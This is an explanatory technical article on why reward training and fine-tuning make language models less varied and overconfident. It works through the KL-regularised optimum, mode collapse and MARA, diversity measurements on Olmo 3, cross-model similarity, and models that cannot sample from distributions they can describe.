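Training with rewards usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of a complete answer $y$, the objective is

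$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

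$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is constant, and the second is a KL divergence that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised. If two answers each have a reference probability of 0.5, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then the odds of the higher-reward answer increase by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12.

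The same formula shows how rewarding correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a reference model gives the first of two options a probability of 0.7, and that option is right for 70% of the questions the model can't tell apart. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the first option earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. With $\beta = 0.2$, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by $e^2$ again, raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.95, although the option is still right only 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the probability matches that frequency, but expected reward is highest when the model always picks the option more likely to be right.

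| Share of cases in which the first option is right | Its probability after reward training | The same at a temperature of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.87 |

In this idealised case, a single temperature reverses nearly all the sharpening because the log-odds grow by a similar factor in each row. The factor is about $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, or 3.5 here, in the middle of the scale and somewhat smaller near the ends.

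Reward training does not always sharpen a model's probabilities. If the reference probabilities of two answers are 0.88 and 0.12 and the less likely answer has a reward advantage of 0.1, the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ is close to an even split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that DPO has the same optimum under DPO's assumptions about how people choose between responses. Whether the optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the human responses. For example, if 95% of people would give the first answer, the reference probabilities are more spread out than the human responses.

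### When several answers are equally good

A paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 argues that training of this kind is bound to reduce variety, even if it works perfectly. In it, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio between two answers at the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

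They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At this value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than $10^{43}$, so the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on a single answer.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty strength $\beta$. Suppose a maths problem has two valid solutions with reference probabilities of 0.60 and 0.04, and wrong answers have the other 0.36. With a reward of 1 for valid answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta = 0.05$, the wrong answers practically disappear. The valid solutions rise to about 0.94 and 0.06, still a ratio of 15 to 1.

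*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never turn up in practice. The two papers define collapse differently, and GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful to anyone who draws samples.

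Training can narrow the outputs further than the formula implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something other than the optimum caused the collapse.

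*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that probabilities sharpen because the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, so training moves it toward the best one it can reach. Suppose one reachable distribution is varied and gives valid answers 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference model. Another always gives the same valid answer and has a divergence of 3. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the repetitive distribution scores higher when $0.01 > 2.5\beta$, or $\beta < 0.004$. A weak penalty therefore lets a small gain in validity outweigh a large loss of variety. The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction.

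*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Without a penalty, the expected reward is the same however a model divides its probability between two equally good answers, so if chance shifts probability towards one of them during training, nothing shifts it back. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes rare successes count for more. The result with 1 and 2 is consistent with both accounts.

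GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves the reward unchanged for any answer below some threshold of quality. Among the answers above the threshold, it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$, and gives each good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

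In the formula for the optimum, the last term cancels the reference probability of $y$, so every good answer ends up equally likely. In the maths example, the less common solution would get a reward of 1.135 instead of 1, and both solutions would have a probability of about 0.5. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it requires only a small change to existing training code.

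With this change, many runs on the task with 1 and 2 produced both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right. The gains were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. The better of two MARA versions averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.01 before training and 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard algorithms, each with a standard error of about 0.25. On a measure based on similarity of meaning, all four trained models gave less varied answers than the original.

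MARA makes good answers equally likely regardless of how often people would give them, so it does not restore calibration, and its designers do not claim that it does. If a question has only one right answer, MARA can vary the wording but still pushes the probability of wrong answers towards zero.

### A preference for typical text

So far, equal rewards have left the reference ratios alone. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on prompting models for more varied answers, argues that human preference data break this equality in a consistent direction. People tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, so a reward model that learns from their choices will favour answers that were already probable. The paper writes the reward as

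$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, leaving out a noise term that cancels. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and only the power matters. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2.5, and reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.73 and 0.27. Repeated preference for the slightly more typical joke or story can therefore reduce variety even when nobody thinks it is better. (How much variety models lose in practice is the subject of the next section.)

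The paper estimates $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. It contains 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigns a higher probability tends to be rated more helpful, and the estimates of $\alpha$ are 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. An increase of one standard deviation in the log-probability difference raises the odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47%.

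These figures don't necessarily reflect a bias. Of two equally correct responses, one can be clearer or better organised, and well-written text may also be more probable. But any part of the reward that rises in line with the log reference probability sharpens the optimal distribution, whether or not the raters had good reasons for their preferences.

A bigger problem is that the estimates can't go straight into the exponent, because they use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $n$ tokens, the exponent would be $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and 100-token answers, this is 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 6.7 at $\beta = 0.001$, so the data support the direction of the effect far better than its size.

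Raising probabilities to a power can also be useful. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies how the exponent affects the chance that a sampled answer is correct. If $P$ is that chance and $\gamma$ the exponent, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\gamma} = P(1-P)\left(\overline{\log \pi}_{\text{right}} - \overline{\log \pi}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the right and wrong answers at the current level of sharpening. Accuracy therefore rises with sharpening as long as the right answers have higher log-probabilities on average. This is often the case when a base model works through school maths problems and the right answer has only a modest lead. In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) finds that sharpening at the time of sampling can compete with reinforcement learning on task rewards. Some of the accuracy that reinforcement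 learning adds may thus come from concentrating probability on answers the model already favoured.

### What a temperature can undo

If post-training only raised the probabilities to some power, dividing the logits by the same number would reverse it exactly. For example, a temperature of 2.5 would turn 0.73 and 0.27 back into 0.6 and 0.4. It would also spread out confidence values that sharpening had pushed together near 1, turning 0.99 and 0.999 into 0.86 and 0.94.

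A single temperature cannot restore the reference probabilities when post-training changes some questions more than others. Suppose two questions each have two answers at 0.5, and a reward gap moves the first question's answers to 0.88 and 0.12 but leaves the second question's unchanged. No finite temperature returns the first question to an even split. A single temperature also fails when the reward changes the order of the answers. If the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the second answer has a reward advantage of 0.1, and $\beta = 0.05$, then the second answer rises to 0.83 and remains more likely at any finite temperature.

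Temperature acts on each token separately, but the formulas above apply to whole answers, and the two can give different results when an answer has more than one token. Suppose a model is asked in which city a writer died. It begins with "London" 60% of the time, followed by "England" or "UK" equally often, and otherwise writes just "Paris". The three whole answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Raising these to the power 2.5 and renormalising gives "Paris" a probability of 0.51, more than the two "London" answers combined, whereas sharpening each token by the same power raises "London" to 0.73. If training had sharpened the whole answers, applying a temperature of 2.5 to each token would then give "London" a probability of about 0.50 instead of the original 0.60.

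If the temperature of 2.5 that repaired Anthropic's RLHF model matches the exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$, then $\alpha$ was 1.5 times $\beta$, but that match is only an inference. If the three evaluations used lettered options, each answer was a single token, so there was no difference between sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers when calibration was measured. But RLHF rewarded whole responses in conversation, and it may not have sharpened the probabilities of option letters by the same power. The repair also doesn't require a preference for typical text, since in the two-option example a reward for correctness alone left probabilities that one temperature could largely correct.

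## How far post-training narrows open-ended outputs

The formulas for reward training show why a model's probability might concentrate on a few answers, but finding out how much variety models lose requires measurement. Character names are an easy thing to measure. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model picked each name at random from a list of 14. Banning the most common names led the models to repeat other names instead.

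### How to measure variety

Counting identical answers works for names, but longer answers rarely repeat word for word. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) instead uses four measures, each computed on 16 answers to the same prompt.

Embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ of length 1, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers, the distance is

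$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Suppose the 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between them. Then 64 of the 120 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have 0, so $D$ is 0.53.

The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers. It takes the $K \times K$ matrix of cosines, divides it by $K$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one:

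$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers have two eigenvalues of 0.5, so they score 2. But sixteen slight variations on one idea can also score near 2. For example, if every pair of answers has a cosine similarity of 0.88, the score is 1.9.

Lexical variety is the number of different token sequences in the 16 answers, divided by the number expected in the same amount of text drawn at random from the vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues average this ratio over sequences of one to five tokens. The division corrects for length, since longer answers contain more sequences.

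The last measure, contradiction, uses a classifier to estimate the probability that one answer entails another and the probability that the two contradict. The score is 1 plus the average probability of contradiction minus the average probability of entailment. It is 0 if all the answers entail one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction is more probable than entailment on average. The classifier compares sentences in the same position in two answers, so the score is a rough guide for long texts.

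### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, ranged from summaries and code to stories and contested topics. All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at this setting than at its recommended temperature of 1, a small drop compared with the differences between models.

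Three lines of models were trained from the base model. The Think line went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with data from more sources and without reasoning traces. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

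The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

In the Think line, nearly all the narrowing came from supervised fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning being the main cause. Log loss trains a model to match its data, and the fine-tuning data here were answers from two teacher models, which are much less varied than text on the web.

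The data matter more than the Instruct row shows. The Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's variety. Training on broader data raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore narrowed the outputs with one dataset and widened them with another. Preference optimisation then removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it removed little from the Think model because little remained. However, the two models were also trained on different preference data, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

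The RL-Zero figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these models had changed little from the base model and so could be expected to keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. When another model judged their stories against the base model's, they won about half the time.

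Longer training on code raised one RL-Zero model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from below 20% to about 66%, and its programs were still as varied overall as the base model's (0.44 and 0.41). In the Instruct line, however, a single stage of reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. Neither result directly tests the KL-regularised optimum, because the Olmo 3 developers trained without a KL penalty.

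Reinforcement learning can increase variety if it rewards differences between answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that gives Qwen3-8B the same prompt under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for how much it differs from the most similar other answer. An answer earns this reward only if it meets a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. In its diverse setting, the method also uses the numbered roles at inference, so part of the variety comes from changing the prompt.

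### Reasoning traces and vocabulary

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might lead them towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer at once. Their diversity figures all exclude the reasoning text. Across the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 with and without reasoning, although its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75% without it. So the narrow range of answers does not depend on the written reasoning. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and the model gives the same few answers most often even when it skips the reasoning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues likewise found that turning on reasoning left the variety of names unchanged.

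Summarisation is an exception in Karouzos and colleagues' figures, although they write that no task recovered its variety. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also became much worse. The share of news summaries that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the extra variety probably came from mistakes.

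Post-training can increase lexical variety while making outputs more similar in meaning. On story prompts, lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. For example, sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias could share almost no five-word sequences and still be much the same story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern of Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Part of the increase in lexical variety may come from less repetition within each answer, because the measure counts repetition both within and between answers. A base model that repeats its own phrases would therefore score low however different its stories were.

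On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the final Think and Instruct models had almost the same embedding distance (0.091 and 0.090), less than a quarter of the base model's. But the Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, with a contradiction score of 1.04, compared with 0.95 for the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different positions or inconsistency.

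### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some narrowing is desirable. A base model that gets 44% of its maths answers wrong can be wrong in many ways, so correcting those errors reduces variety. To separate this effect from narrowing among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check them. The last column below shows the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

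| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of fall among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
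| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the variety lost on IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy an instruction, was in acceptable answers. The share was 57 to 64% on the maths tasks and less than 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all the loss was in programs that didn't work. They also give 38% for MBPP, but their data imply 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the Think model, so they may have reported the share due to errors by mistake. The structure of the programs supports the higher figures. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model, while correct HumanEval programs stayed at 0.59.

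The split is approximate because it uses only prompts with at least two correct answers, which a weak base model produces mainly on easy problems. The base model's correct answers may therefore look more alike than they would on the full set, which would make the narrowing look smaller than it is.

When a prompt asks for something random, there are no errors to remove, so removing errors can't explain a loss of variety. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that aligned models can be less random and less creative than their base models. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 is consistent with this finding. In creative writing, though, people may accept less variety in exchange for better prose. The final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's embedding distance on story prompts, yet a judge model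 preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Narrowing also affects confidence, because one way to measure confidence is by how often repeated answers agree. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. The agreement among the Think model's answers was mostly justified, since the model was right 93% of the time.

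The results are more worrying on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers became far more alike between the base model and the final Think model, with embedding distance falling from 0.353 to 0.075, while accuracy slipped from 10.0% to 8.6%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Liu's related finding that 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced only one group of equivalent answers after alignment. Semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones among those questions.

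### Similarity between different models

Different models can give similar answers to open-ended requests, so asking several assistants may not recover the variety that each one lacks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and drew 50 answers to each from 25 models at a temperature of 1. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in a description of phone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

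Answers to unrelated requests have cosines of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used Jiang and colleagues' data to compare answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times the baseline, so the answers are more alike than the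 shared prompt alone would make them, but by far less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The original study's best-known example, that metaphors about time fall into two visible groups, with time as a river or as a weaver, is only partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of that study's models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, with many rare alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics they tried with newer models. Asking the newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

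Neither study shows whether models are less varied than people. People have long compared time to a river, so a faithful model of human writing would often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The main comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* is between finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of post-training. The Olmo 3 study can isolate that effect because it uses the same prompts to measure a base model and the models trained from it.

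### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

A larger model might be expected to retain more variety because it has learned about more subjects. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the opposite in two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They had a judge model label stories by attributes such as location, genre and main character, then averaged the entropy of the labels. The entropy rose with size in base models but generally fell with size in their instruction-tuned versions. Prompts that asked for several different stories at once helped without closing the gap. (The next section takes up prompts that ask for a distribution.)

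In their own training runs, Springer and colleagues found that models that fitted the fine-tuning data better produced less varied stories, and that more fine-tuning examples made the problem worse. This fits the Olmo 3 result, in which a narrow dataset did most of the damage. Their remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing. If $z$ is a short description of what an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is about, then

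$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $R$ is the distribution over subjects and $Q$ is the way the model writes about a given subject. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. If most of the stories in the fine-tuning data are about lighthouses, a model learns to write better stories and also to write about lighthouses.

Annotation-anchored training aims to change only $Q$. During pretraining, each document begins with notes on its topic, field, actions and the people or things in it, so the model learns a broad distribution over such notes. The fine-tuning examples also include notes between the prompt and the answer, but the loss covers only the answer tokens. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to answer given the notes, without directly training it to predict them. Given a new prompt, the model samples notes and then writes an answer to match.

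On the story task, a model of 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues report up to six times less collapse than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the results improved with model size. The method can't help an existing assistant, because the notes must be part of pretraining. It also doesn't fully preserve the distribution over subjects. The same weights produce the notes and the answer, so training on the answer can still shift which notes the model writes.

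## When a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it

An assistant asked for the odds of a fair coin will write "50% heads, 50% tails", but if asked to toss one, it may give the same side nearly every time. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a single toss, 50 times in each of four languages, with reasoning switched off. In English, GPT-5.1 answered heads 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. But Grok 4 Fast came within two percentage points of an even split in Chinese, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split evenly in Spanish, although it gave the same side in all its Chinese trials.

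If a model can write out the right distribution but its samples are too narrow, the information is available to it, and the spread is lost in the readout, when the model turns that information into samples.

### One answer where several were due

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested the gap between describing and sampling, mainly on GPT-4o. Each prompt stated a target distribution and asked for one draw from it, and they made 200 separate calls per target at temperature 1. For four targets, they also recorded the difference between the two highest logits among the permitted answers. The last column gives the temperature that would bring the top two answers to the requested ratio.

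| Target | Requested shares | Most common answer | Logit gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.70, 0.30 | 100% | 14.75 | 17 |
| Three options | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 98% | 3.75 | 7 |
| 1 or 5, nothing between | 0.50, 0.50 | 100% | 9.21 | None |
| Five options, uneven | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 100% | Over 16 | At least 56 |
| Five options, even | 0.20 each | 94.3% | – | – |

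Logit gaps are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a gap of 14 means odds of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to one, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's service allows, the gap halves to 7 and the odds are still about 1,100 to one, so an answer that should appear in 30% of calls would appear in about one in 1,100. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a temperature $T$ of about 17, because $14/T$ must equal $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

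Even a service that allowed this temperature would return nonsense, because a high temperature flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens have logits 20 below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 17, each has $e^{-20/17}$, or 0.31, times that token's probability, so together they are about 31,000 times as likely as it is. Restricting the output to the permitted answers would avoid that problem, but no finite temperature would produce the even split between 1 and 5.

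The request for variety made the collapse worse. Without the stated shares, the gap between the two options was 6.5 nats, less than half the gap with them. When Jang and colleagues swapped the shares so that B had 70%, every answer changed from A to B. The stated distribution thus affected the output only by determining which single answer the model gave.

GPT-4o had the same trouble when the prompt didn't specify a distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

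### Why lists and descriptions work

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five targets. They scored each by total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert P(x) - Q(x) \rvert$$

After 200 draws from five equally likely options, even a perfect sampler would have a distance of about 0.06 from the target distribution by chance. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, and their average distances were between 0.43 and 0.52. Telling the model about its bias hardly helped, and neither did showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. Of the other two prompts, one asked for 20 draws in a single list and the other asked for the probabilities themselves. Both had an average distance of 0.03.

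One of the failed prompts gave the model a valid sampling algorithm. The model had to write the cumulative distribution, pick a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and return the option whose range contained $u$. On the 70/30 target, it did the last step correctly every time, but its values of $u$ all fell between 0.23 and 0.65. Every value below 0.7 corresponds to A, so the model always returned A.

The lists succeeded without real randomness. Across ten lists for the same target, the order of the items was almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. For the fair coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. In a list, each item can depend on the items before it, so the model can keep the proportions right as it writes. Separate calls don't include the earlier outputs. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one item, the failure returned in full.

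These results show that GPT-4o can produce a spread of answers, but they are weak evidence about what it has learned, because the prompt states the target distribution and describing it is close to copying.

### How much of this comes from post-training

Base models are imperfect samplers too, but post-training made sampling worse in all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the tuned Llama model did better than its base at the 70/30 target.

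The comparison has a flaw, since the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned ones saw none. A second experiment removes it. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the tuned and base weights, $\tau$, and tested models with weights

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

using the same prompt throughout. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.46 at $\alpha = 1$, the released assistant, and 0.52 at $\alpha = 1.25$. Further training alone doesn't explain the change, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code sampled slightly better than the base model (0.17).

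In OLMo-2, an earlier family than the Olmo 3 models in the previous section, the distance grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Each stage started from the model produced by the one before, so these figures don't show what each method would do alone.

Newer assistants differ a good deal. On the same five targets, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls. All five newer models could list draws in nearly the right proportions.

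### Simulated survey respondents

Opinion surveys are a fairer test of what a model has learned, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and pool many replies, treating each as one draw.

Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 Pew Research Center questions, using 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They also ran 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. The answer never changed in 57 of the pairs, and in 80 the model gave the same answer in more than 90% of calls. A real person asked the same question 50 times would also be fairly consistent, but each persona's six attributes fit many people who disagree with one another, and the model gives nearly all of them the same view.

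The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Personas matched to the people who had actually answered each question did no better (0.48). When a single call asked GPT-4o for the population's distribution, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description was closer than the personas' answers, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. So GPT-4o had information about how opinion divides that was missing from its simulated respondents' answers. Some of the improvement must come from having any spread at all, since almost any spread is closer to Pew's results than a collapsed sample.

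*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found, across nine behavioural-science tasks, that the distributions models described tended to be closer to human data than the ones they produced by sampling. The models' rankings under the two methods correlated at only 0.51, so a model that is good at describing a population may be mediocre at simulating its members. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs of a model varied much less than people did, and in most experiments Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions were closer to the human responses than its repeated runs were. That comparison used only ten runs per item, which puts sampling at a disadvantage. Even a perfect sampler drawing ten times from five equally likely answers would produce a distribution that is, on average, 0.24 away from the true one.

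*CogGym* also points out that the methods measure different things. Repeated runs show how much a model's own answers vary, whereas a description is the model's prediction of how people will answer. A model could correctly predict that the public is split and still give the same answer on every run without contradicting itself. The sampled answers are wrong only if someone treats them as a sample of the public's answers.

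Some uses, such as simulations in which each agent must act on its own opinion, need individual answers. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words did almost nothing. Differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variety was not just noise. It is still unexplained why changing the order of the options recovers part of the missing distribution.

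### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method based on this gap. Its designers attribute much of the narrowing to typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this example prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program outside the model then draws one of the five in proportion to the stated probabilities, so a joke with a stated probability of 0.2 comes up in a fifth of the draws. Because the program makes the random choice, the model's weakness at sampling doesn't affect the draw.

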